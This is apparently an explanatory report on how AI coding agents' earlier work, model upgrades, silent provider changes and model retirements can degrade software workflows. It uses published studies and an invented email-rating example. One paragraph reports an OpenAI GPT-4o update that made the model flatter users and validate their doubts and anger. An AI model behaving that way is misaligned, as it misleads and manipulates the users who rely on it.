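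Most of the drop came from tasks that began with the agent's own code already failing earlier tests, which happened in 68% of the comparisons. Agents hardly ever repaired these faults, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% of the same tasks when agents started from the developers' code. Part of that gap is automatic, because an old failure counts against the agent until someone fixes it. But the agents' success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 points lower. Weighted by the number of tasks, these cases account for more than nine-tenths of the overall 5.6-point drop.

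The code debt that CodeThread seemed to reveal didn't show up when the inherited code passed all its earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved, which left 619 comparisons. In these, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a margin of error from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

The 68% figure would probably be lower in a well-run firm. The agents passed the hidden tests on only about 43% of first tasks, and in 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent hadn't produced a usable change on the preceding task. A firm would normally notice that before moving on. Some other failures arose because the tests didn't recognise names that the agent had chosen differently from the developers. Agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task when the inherited code ran normally but gave wrong answers, and a reviewer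 is likely to miss such errors. Models stronger than these two should leave fewer of them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments studied agent-written code that had passed its tests, but only CodeThread found that code harder to build on. The experiments' designs differ in several ways.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
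| Agent's earlier work | Rewriting emptied functions from a description | One or two real changes from the project's history |
| Next task | Always depends on the rewritten code | Builds on earlier changes in 145 of 200 cases |
| Tests the earlier code passed | The project's existing tests | Hidden tests for each earlier task |
| Attempts per starting point | One | One |
| Effect of starting from agent code that passed | About 5.5 points worse on average | 2.7 points better, but possibly no different |

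The number of attempts was the same, so it can't explain the disagreement by itself, but chance makes the disagreement look slightly larger than it is. Counting only tests for the new task, the SWE-Maintain agents did 1.1 points worse when they started from their own code, with a margin of error extending to 3.8 points worse. CodeThread's average also has a margin of error, and a true drop of around 3.5 points would just about fit both results. The results still conflict on the stricter measure, which also requires old features to keep working and is closer to CodeThread's definition of success.

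The choice of models is a possible explanation, but it is hard to test. The models in CodeThread are older, and newer ones may write code that is easier to extend. But CodeThread's results varied a lot between models of roughly the same age. GPT-5's performance barely dropped on the three SWE-Bench collections, while GLM 4.7's dropped on every benchmark. Neither experiment included the strongest models now available.

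Differences in the tasks seem more important. In CodeThread, agents had to recreate functions that the rest of the project relied on. If the description left out a detail, such as what to do with an empty input, the agent could depart from behaviour that other code depended on. An agent adding a new feature has less existing behaviour to preserve. Changed input checks are therefore probably more common in CodeThread than in everyday work, yet they explain only about a fifth of the failures that Patel and colleagues traced.

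The size of the work also differed. Half the projects in SWE-Maintain had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' changes typically affected 17 lines. The average drop in CodeThread was 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where a typical fix touches one file, and 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where fixes touch about five. Code debt may become noticeable only when a task involves more code than an agent can keep track of. That would also fit with He and colleagues' view that high complexity slowed whole projects, although neither experiment found that complexity predicted an agent's failures.

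SWE-Maintain may also have understated any effect, since more than a quarter of its later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. But Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to benefit from their own earlier code when it had touched the functions they needed next. If agents' working code were generally hard to build on, one would expect those tasks to go worse. This result was exploratory and based on 53 successes, so it is weak evidence.

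Human-written code could have had an unfair advantage in both experiments. It comes from public projects, so the models may have seen it during training, perhaps along with the solution to the next task. That would make agents' code look worse even if nothing were wrong with it. CodeThread also discarded agent versions that already solved the next problem, which removed some of the agents' best results. SWE-Maintain made a similar exclusion, but this affected only ten tasks.

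SWE-Maintain contains at least one case of code debt in code that had passed its tests. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers defined some missing terms once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, but later code from the project relied on the shared definitions. When the agent then had to add a way of writing weekdays, eight of ten tests failed because those terms were still undefined. The agent's narrower fix left more work for later, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, since the later code was written with the developers' version in mind and anyone adding it to the agent's version would probably have seen the error at once.

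In these experiments, inherited failures are a larger and better-established problem than code debt in working code. Such debt probably exists on bigger tasks, but the best estimate of its effect is a few percentage points, and the effect could be close to zero on small tasks. Neither experiment tested people, who may struggle with code that an agent reads easily. Borg and colleagues tested people but not agents' code, so nobody has measured how much longer a person takes to extend such code.

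A firm can act on inherited failures without first settling the question of code debt. The agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't run the hidden tests, but a firm's agents can run every test from earlier tasks after each change and fix what they have broken before anyone builds on it. In the python_unidiff case, one test comparing the results of reading the same list from a file and from memory could have caught the fault at the first task.

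## Why a better model can break a working system

Rerunning every old test after each change protects ordinary code well, but a workflow that runs on a model can start giving different results without anyone editing it. When a newer model replaces the old one, some steps that used to work may fail, even if the new model gets more answers right overall.

### Gains minus losses

A regression is something that worked before a change and works less well after it. A negative flip is a regression in a single case, which the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. On a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5 correctly picked the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, picked the howler monkey. *Mitigating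 Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image recognition, describes the opposite, a positive flip, as the desirable outcome of an update.

Every test case falls into one of four groups. Both models get it right, both get it wrong, only the old one gets it right, or only the new one does. Cases where the models agree count the same in both scores, so they cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves

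**change in score = share of cases gained − share of cases lost**

Suppose the coffee-machine firm has 1,000 old emails whose correct urgency ratings it knows. The old model rates 900 of them correctly and the new one 920, so the score rises by two percentage points. The new model may have fixed 20 of the old model's mistakes and made no new ones. Or it may have fixed 80 and made 60 new ones, which gives the same score but means that 60 customers' emails that used to go to the right place in the queue now go to the wrong one.

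Researchers report losses as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases the old model got right. The 60 spoiled ratings are 6% of all the emails and 6.7% of the 900 that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate in the second way. The two figures are close here because the old model was usually right, but they can be far apart when the old model was often wrong.

Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open models to see whether they could predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong. The old model's low confidence in an answer explained only some of these flips, and fewer on harder tasks. Measures of how far the old and new models' outputs differed helped more on difficult mathematics and on code, but no single measure worked best for every task and every update. These measures also require access to a model's inner workings, which commercial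 providers don't give their customers.

### What changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single negative flip may be due to chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran each of 900 test items 50 times on each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether an answer follows precise instructions. Only the model's name changed between runs, as when a firm upgrades by editing one line.

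Xu and Wu called an item reliably worse if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be explained by chance. A drop from 45 correct answers in 50 to 30 would count, but a drop from 45 to 40 would not. To check their method, they randomly shuffled the answers between the old and new models 1,000 times, applied the same rules, and found no reliable changes.

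| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
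| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points. GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts (11.3%) and reliably worse on 25 (8.3%). The gap between these shares is three points rather than 1.9 because the average gives more weight to prompts whose scores changed a lot, and includes changes too small or too uncertain for Xu and Wu to call reliable. In mathematics, the score rose by 7.3 points, but GPT-5.5 still solved 6% of the problems less often than GPT-5.4 did.

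Asking each question only once would have been a poor way to measure these losses. Xu and Wu repeated the comparison using one randomly chosen answer per item from each model, this time including the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol. They found 175 flips from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were on items that had become reliably worse. Another 115 items had become reliably worse but showed no such flip.

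These shares are probably too high for routine office work. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. They rejected several popular tests as too predictable, including MMLU-Pro, where only two of the 30 questions they sampled left enough room for change. The firm's emails may be more like MMLU-Pro than olympiad mathematics.

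### Right answers in the wrong format

The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but almost all of that loss came from formatting. The test's official strict scoring applies each rule to the exact text of the answer, while its official loose scoring first removes some superficial formatting. Under loose scoring, the drop was only 0.04 points. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed under both methods rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

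A person might not notice a change like this. Suppose the firm's new model puts its ratings in bold, so the code receives `**4**` instead of the bare number it expects. If the code stops, the error is at least obvious. But a cautious programmer may have written the code to record any unreadable rating as a 1, which would move the leaking boiler to the bottom of the queue without warning anyone.

Strict scoring is therefore the better guide for a firm whose code reads the answers, and Xu and Wu use it as their main measure. Loose scoring is fairer when people read the answers, or when the code already removes stray formatting. The same upgrade could break one firm's workflow but not another's, even if both send the same prompts. A few lines of code would deal with the asterisks, but someone would first have to find out that they were the problem.

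### A workflow with ten prompts

Many workflows contain more than one prompt, and an upgrade can make any of them worse. Suppose a workflow has ten prompts, and each has an 8.3% chance of getting reliably worse in an upgrade, the share that Xu and Wu found for instruction following between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If the prompts are independent, the chance that none gets worse is 0.917^10, or about 42%. So at least one prompt would get worse in about 58% of upgrades, even though the average score went up.

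This calculation treats the firm's prompts as random draws from the test, but real prompts may be much easier. If each prompt had a 1% chance of getting worse, at least one of the ten would get worse in about 10% of upgrades. If the chance were 13.3%, the share for the move from GPT-5.5 to Sol, that would happen in 76% of upgrades.

The prompts also probably don't fail independently. Prompts in one workflow often have the same author and demand the same output format, so a new model that adds bold type could break several at once. Fewer than 58% of upgrades would then break something, but each of those would break more prompts. In the extreme case where all ten prompts fail together or not at all, only 8.3% of upgrades would break anything, but those would break the whole workflow.

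A test item is also a single fixed question, while the firm's rating prompt handles a different email every time. "Worse" is less clear-cut for a prompt, because it may do worse on some emails and better on others. Even a reliably worse prompt may not fail every time. If its success rate falls from 100% to 80%, most runs still work, so the fault is harder to notice. The 58% is a reason to expect losses somewhere in a large workflow, but the true figure for any particular firm could be very different.

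### Habits nobody wrote down

Workflows break in this way partly because of how people write prompts. A developer usually starts with a short prompt, looks at some outputs and adds an instruction wherever the model does something unwanted. The developer has no reason to add one for what the model already does right. The finished prompt therefore has instructions that correct the old model's unwanted behavior but none that specify the good behavior it showed by default, and the rest of the workflow may rely on both.

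*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well those unstated good habits survive an update. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated only ten of the 20. They then ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, all since superseded, and checked the outputs against all 20 requirements.

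In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and worst on conditional ones, such as warning about the weather.

Updates made these guesses less dependable. Most combinations of prompt and requirement stayed about the same or improved when the model changed, but 22.9% regressed. Large regressions, of more than 20%, affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Even a small update could cause a large regression. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim if the prompt didn't mention it.

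The results on format may help explain the losses that Xu and Wu found. If models usually guess the right format, developers will tend to leave it out of their prompts, even though it is what their code relies on most. But Xu and Wu did state the instructions in their test, so their results also show that the next model may not follow a rule even when it is written down.

Programmers knew about this kind of dependence long before language models. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not it is documented. A language model's documentation specifies very little about any particular answer, so almost all the model behavior that a workflow relies on is undocumented.

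*Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production*, an Executive Brief piece based on a VentureBeat article, describes how such a habit failed at one company. The company's system turned requests such as "sales for January to March in the Northeast" into database queries. A model filled in a form with separate fields for a description and filters such as dates and region. The prompt didn't specify plain language for the description, but several versions of Claude Sonnet had always used it.

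After the team moved from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5, the new model sometimes put the filters in the description and left the filter field empty. Some queries then ran without filters and returned sales for every period or every region. At other times, the model asked what the user wanted, and the system could not handle a question as a reply. The account is second-hand and gives no figure for how often this happened. Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* points out that a similar change in a consumer chatbot would probably only be annoying.

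The team could have forced answers into a fixed form, which many APIs allow. That would keep out a clarifying question, but it can't ensure that the date in the date field is right. The team could also have added the missing rule, but Yang and colleagues found that models followed each requirement less well as the prompt stated more of them, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. They instead stated only the requirements that a given model fails to meet unprompted, which shortened prompts and raised accuracy by an average of 4.8%. However, a prompt tuned so closely to one model may need tuning again for the next.

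This fits the principle that "changing anything changes everything", from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) by Sculley and colleagues at Google. The principle refers to systems that learn to combine many inputs, where changing one input changes how much weight the others get. Instructions in a prompt interact in a similar way, so a line that fixes one behaviour can disturb another, seemingly unrelated one.

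### One upgrade, two prompts

An upgrade can make one prompt much worse and another better at the same job. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied a task that companies use to test search engines, in which a model grades how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. The study ran the same prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, and compared the models' grades with those of human judges.

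UMBRELA uses one prompt to lead the model through grading a passage. EXAM first has a model write questions for each query, then grades the passage by how well it answers them. On a collection of passages from 2019, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut UMBRELA's exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% but raised EXAM's from 39.0% to 45.1%.

Figures from Yu and colleagues imply that when UMBRELA was upgraded, the new model got wrong nearly half of the grades that the old one had got right. They report the loss as 28.0% of the old model's correct grades, but that would have lowered agreement by at most 16 points. Over their two collections, agreement fell by 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, so the 28.0% must be a share of all grades.

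Losses can also be large when an upgrade improves overall agreement with human judges. Using UMBRELA, Llama 3.1 agreed with the judges about 15 percentage points more often than Llama 3. It corrected 21.8% of all grades, but another 6.7% went from right to wrong. Because Llama 3 had graded less than a quarter of the passages correctly, the upgrade lost more than a quarter of those correct grades. Minor updates caused smaller losses, with only 2.3% of grades getting worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

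To find out why grades got worse, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer models across several versions of Gemini Flash. With UMBRELA, the most common problem was that the newer model gave too much weight to one detail (31.3%). With EXAM, the reasoning was sound but the final grade contradicted it in 18.3% of cases. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

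Some of the lost grades may not be real errors, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion. The best result for any model and method was 69% agreement. A newer model that grades more strictly than the human judges isn't necessarily less capable, but it still disrupts a workflow built around the old standard. The coffee-machine firm would have the same problem if a new model applied a different but defensible standard for a 5.

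### New versions, silent changes and changed settings

Customers could choose whether to adopt the upgrades discussed so far, at least until the provider retired the old version. Behaviour can also change without anyone outside the provider doing anything. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, warns that a model can behave differently under the same name and that it runs on infrastructure its customers can't see. Providers may also change a setting or the harness around the model without changing the model itself.

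Anthropic is in effect a customer of its own models, because its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the agent's move to a new model, Opus 4.7, in April 2026. The new model wrote much longer answers than its predecessor. Anthropic had started adapting the harness weeks before the release, and it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100.

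Anthropic released the instruction with the model after several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. It then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each did. In one test, the agent did 3% worse with the instruction, on both the new model and the previous one. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release. It was meant to shorten the answers but had also made the code worse, the kind of side effect Sculley and colleagues warned about.

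*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how a model changed while its name stayed the same. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more flattering and more inclined to validate users' doubts and anger. The company hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

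That update reached people using ChatGPT, so it should not have affected a workflow that called a dated version of the model through the API. Pinning, which means naming one exact, dated version, is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't protect a firm from faults in the infrastructure that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged that some Claude models had been giving worse answers. Customers were calling the same models as before, but InfoQ (2025) reports that three separate bugs in infrastructure, such as the system that routes requests to computers, had caused the decline.

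On 4 March 2026, Anthropic also lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default and many complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. The company restored the old default on 7 April.

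From 26 March, a bug in the harness could also cause the agent to lose its record of why it had taken earlier steps, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's changes affected different users at different times, so the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Customers who called the models directly through the API had none of these problems.

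All of these cases look much the same to a user, who sees worse answers for no obvious reason, but what the user can do differs. A firm that chooses a new version can test it on old emails first and delay the move if the ratings get worse. After a silent change, worse answers may be the first warning. A changed default is often easy to undo once someone realises that it, rather than the model, is causing the problem.

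In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT models from different dates and showed that performance on the same task could change between them.

### When the new model is still worth having

The same arithmetic applies to gains. In the ten-prompt example, if each prompt has an 11.3% chance of getting reliably better, at least one will do so in about 70% of upgrades. In the full upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 of Xu and Wu's 900 items got reliably better and 69 got reliably worse. Many of the rest showed no meaningful change.

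In some upgrades, gains far outnumber losses, as they did when GPT-6 sol replaced GPT-5.6 sol in the security tests of AI reviewers. After Anthropic fixed the forgetfulness bug, it had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, which people and automated checks had missed, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A new model can therefore take over some of the checking and repair that a firm has been paying people to do.

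How much work a better model saves depends on how people handled the old model's errors. Suppose the coffee-machine firm gets 1,000 emails a month and its staff know which kinds the old model rates wrongly. They correct about 100 ratings a month at three minutes each, which takes 300 minutes. The new model gets 80 of those right but makes 60 new mistakes. In the first month, nobody knows to look for the new mistakes, and each takes 30 minutes to sort out later. Including the 20 old errors that remain, the staff spend 1,860 minutes on that month's mistakes.

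By the second month the staff have learned the new pattern, and they correct 80 ratings in 240 minutes. The firm now saves an hour a month compared with the old model, but at that rate it needs 26 months to recover the extra time it spent in the first month. The provider may well have replaced the model again by then. If the new model had made only 10 new mistakes instead of 60, the first month would have taken an hour longer than usual, and the firm would have been ahead before the end of the second.

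In both versions of this invented example, the new model corrects the same 80 errors. The versions differ in how many new errors it makes and how long those errors stay hidden. The firm could shorten that time by comparing the two models on old emails before switching. The average score rises by two points in the bad case and seven in the good one, which hints at the difference, but the firm can't use it to identify which emails to watch.

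Staying with the old model gives up the new one's gains. A search company that went back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would lose the improvement in 21.8% of its grades to recover the 6.7% that got worse. New models can also be cheaper to run, though not always. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 on the mathematics problems, but Sol used 36% more than GPT-5.5 on the instruction-following prompts.

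## Moving a workflow to a replacement model

A firm can keep using its old model only until the provider retires it. Between the announcement of the retirement and the retirement date, the provider calls the model "deprecated", but it still works. A firm can keep an old version of an ordinary software library on its own computers for as long as it likes, but a commercial model runs on the provider's computers. Pinning a workflow to an exact dated version of the model therefore only delays the move. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, workflows that named the dated version stopped working along with those that used the undated name.

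According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI told customers in an email this year that it was retiring models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. A forum post titled *Deprecation notice* reproduces the email.

Google has started to redirect requests for some retired models instead of rejecting them. According to its release notes, it has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, when the older model had been on general release for eight weeks. This keeps workflows running, which most customers will prefer to an outage. But a firm that had pinned the older model now gets answers from a different one, with no error to alert it to the change.

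### How much notice firms get

| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Recent example | After the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 September to 30 November 2026 | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | An "earliest" date for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 | Some requests go to a newer model |

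In about autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page promised at least six months' notice for most models, which is more than it promises now. The company still sets a date, about a year after release, before which it won't retire a model. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, so a firm that adopts each new model at launch can expect a forced move about once a year.

OpenAI gave only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, that it would retire the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Under its policy, it gives six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

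Google has moved its retirement dates both later and earlier. In a forum post titled *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer was trying to leave two models before an announced date in June 2026 but could find only preview versions of their successors. Google then kept both models running past June and said on 18 September that they were not deprecated, but deprecated them six weeks later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, shows that customers had 29 days before Google began sending their requests to newer models. Customers using Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on 13 October, get two weeks' notice before Google redirects their requests in the same way on 15 December.

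Firms that use a model through another company may have different notice periods and deadlines. DigitalOcean, which sells access to models, emails customers 14 days before it retires one. Users of Make, a service for building automated workflows with little programming, had to replace Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 themselves by 15 June 2026 or their workflows would fail. The manager of the coffee-machine firm could easily be one of those users, and might not know which model the workflow calls.

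### Most projects move late

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved a project off a retired model, and matched 5,139 of them to official announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The shutdown date had already passed for 3,933 of these. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves (margin of error 79% to 84%) came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

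The search relied on keywords, and two people who checked 300 of the matches agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after, so correcting for them raised the estimate from 72% to 82%.

Although about four in five moves were late, the applications had not necessarily broken. Kim's summary describes the late moves as coming after the application had started to fail, but the people checking the sample classed only 40% of them as repairs of something broken. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of available models. Some projects had probably stopped using the model long before anyone removed its name, and others may have broken without the programmer saying so. If the 40% is accurate, about a third of all moves were late repairs, which is still a lot for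 an event that providers announce in advance.

Neither popularity nor experience seemed to help projects move on time. Projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, were as late as those with none. Among 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, although the subsequent moves came sooner after the shutdown. One reason may be that providers email the warning to the account that uses the model, which may belong to a contractor who has since left.

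Kim's main explanation is the length of the notice. After correction, 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models were late, on notices of 60 to 114 days. For OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and other assistants that came with a full year's notice, the figure was about 13%. The cases in between don't fit the explanation as well. These shares are uncorrected:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Moves made after the shutdown |
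|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Six months' notice of a model's retirement was often no better than two months'. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the link between notice and lateness was not quite statistically significant. Kim also reports a much more certain result from an analysis of thousands of individual code changes, but all the changes for a given retirement had the same notice, so they can't add much evidence about its effect beyond the 13 retirements.

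The Assistants API is also an unusual case because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name, which, as Kim points out, may have made people plan ahead. It shut down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim collected the data. In the study as a whole, only 27% of late moves came within a month of the shutdown. If the remaining late moves away from the Assistants API arrive at the same pace, the share of late moves will end up nearer 36% than 13%. That would still be far below 89%, so a year's notice probably helps. The study provides much less evidence on whether going from two months to six would help.

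### How retirements break things

The failure is usually obvious, because the provider returns a "not found" error and the feature stops. But 14 of the 180 real moves that the checkers examined (8%) involved a silent failure, in which the application's own code caught the error and replaced it with something else. Users got an apology from a chatbot, an empty result or a switch to demo mode. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every dog. If the coffee-machine firm's code recorded a 3 whenever no rating came back, its queue would look normal while leaks waited behind late deliveries.

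Changing the model's name doesn't always restore service, because the new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. Temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, is a common example. Developers often set it to zero to get steadier answers. Anthropic removed it from the newest version of its API in October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error.

Providers can shut down backup models too. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a developer describes a system that was supposed to switch to other models when its main one failed. Two of the backups were Gemini 2.0 models that Google had shut down on 1 June, and the developer's error logs date from 18 June. A backup normally runs only when the main model fails or someone deliberately tests it, so this kind of fault can stay hidden until the backup is needed.

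Rerouting avoids all of these errors but can hide the change of model. A customer of the software company Vercel benchmarked what was supposed to be Gemini 3 Pro and suspected that it was a different model. The reply, in *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, was that Vercel had switched customers to version 3.1 to prevent an outage in their applications. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, but in a workflow that acts on the model's exact output, a visible failure might do less harm than an unnoticed switch. One firm that used a Gemini preview to make strict decisions told Google that even minor changes in output trends put its whole system at risk.

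### How much code has to change

Most moves are small. Kim sorted the projects by what their code did with the model:

| What the application does | Share of projects | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets an agent use tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model to read | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

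A fine-tuned model is one that a firm has trained further on its own examples. When the provider retires the base model, the fine-tuned version is retired too, and the firm has to train a new one. On OpenAI's self-serve platform, existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, so they will lose that option.

The gap between prompt-only moves (the first row) and the other three types is more reliable than the order of those three. A program sorted the projects by looking for code that indicated each type. In the subset that people checked, prompt-only moves added a median of 7 lines, and the other types had medians between 224 and 411.

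Kim also found that 94% of moves involved editing the program itself, and concluded that nearly everyone writes the model's name directly into the code. This probably overstates how common the practice is, because a team that keeps the name in a setting outside its code can change models without leaving a trace on GitHub, and the study would have missed the change.

The number of lines changed doesn't capture most of the work of testing the new model and rewriting prompts, which the previous section gave reasons for doing. Only 8% of the code changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation suite, a fixed set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. The median of six lines may mean that switching models is easy, or that most people changed the model name without testing the new model.

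### Moving the email workflow

Suppose the provider of the coffee-machine firm's model announces its retirement in 60 days. Changing the name in the code takes a minute. A careful move looks more like this:

1. **Collect real cases.** Someone picks 200 old emails, making sure to include plenty of rare but important ones such as leaks, and the support staff agree on the correct rating for each.
2. **Run both models.** The old model gets 180 right and the new one 184. The firm saves the old model's answers, because it won't be able to produce them again after the shutdown.
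3. **Inspect each case that got worse.** The four-point gain in correct answers consists of 14 emails gained and 10 lost. In six of the ten, the rating is right but in bold type, which the code can't read. In three, the new model has rated a minor complaint as a 5. The staff look at the last one again and decide that the new model was right.
4. **Rewrite.** One line of code removes the bold type. Someone changes the prompt to deal with the inflated ratings and reruns all 200 emails, since the new wording could spoil others. A second batch of emails, which played no part in the rewriting, shows whether the prompt now works in general or only on the first 200.
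5. **Release to a small share of traffic.** For a week the new model rates one email in ten, and the staff watch whether it hands out more 5s than the old one.
6. **Keep a way back.** One setting returns all the mail to the old model, but only until the shutdown. If the firm starts this work on day 55, it has no way back by the time it needs one.

At a minute per email, agreeing on the ratings takes over three hours. If each of the 24 emails whose result changed takes five minutes and the rewriting takes two hours, the firm has spent more than seven hours in total on a change that GitHub would show as a few lines. The next move should take less time because the firm can reuse the emails and their ratings.

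OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, response times and cost before switching. The tools used for this comparison can also need replacing. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommended Promptfoo instead.

### Instructions written for the old model

The three inflated ratings in the example could easily come from the firm's own prompt. Suppose the old model tended to underrate polite emails, so that a customer who wrote "sorry to bother you, but there is water on the floor" got a 2. To correct this, someone added the line "When in doubt, choose the higher rating, and never underestimate a problem." The old model followed the line only partly, and the ratings came out about right. The new model recognizes the problem in a polite email without the line, but it also follows instructions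 more closely, so it applies the line to late deliveries too and rates them too high.

An instruction like this compensates for a specific weakness in the old model. If the replacement doesn't have that weakness, the instruction pushes a correct answer too far. Developers seldom write down which fault an instruction was meant to fix, so they usually can't spot this problem by reading the prompt.

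Google's customers may be having a similar problem. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, it said the model addressed complaints that answers from its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, were too long. Since October, requests for 3.5 Flash have gone to 3.6 Flash. Prompts written to shorten 3.5 Flash's answers now go to a model that is already brief, and the answers may leave out something a customer needed.

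Providers' migration advice covers the more mechanical changes. Google's notes on leaving Gemini 2.5, as Releasebot reproduces them, list settings and techniques that no longer work. One is the prefilled turn, in which a developer writes the first words of the model's answer to steer its form. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through the prompt if they previously relied on temperature. A firm can't learn from such advice which of its own instructions have become harmful, because that depends on the task.

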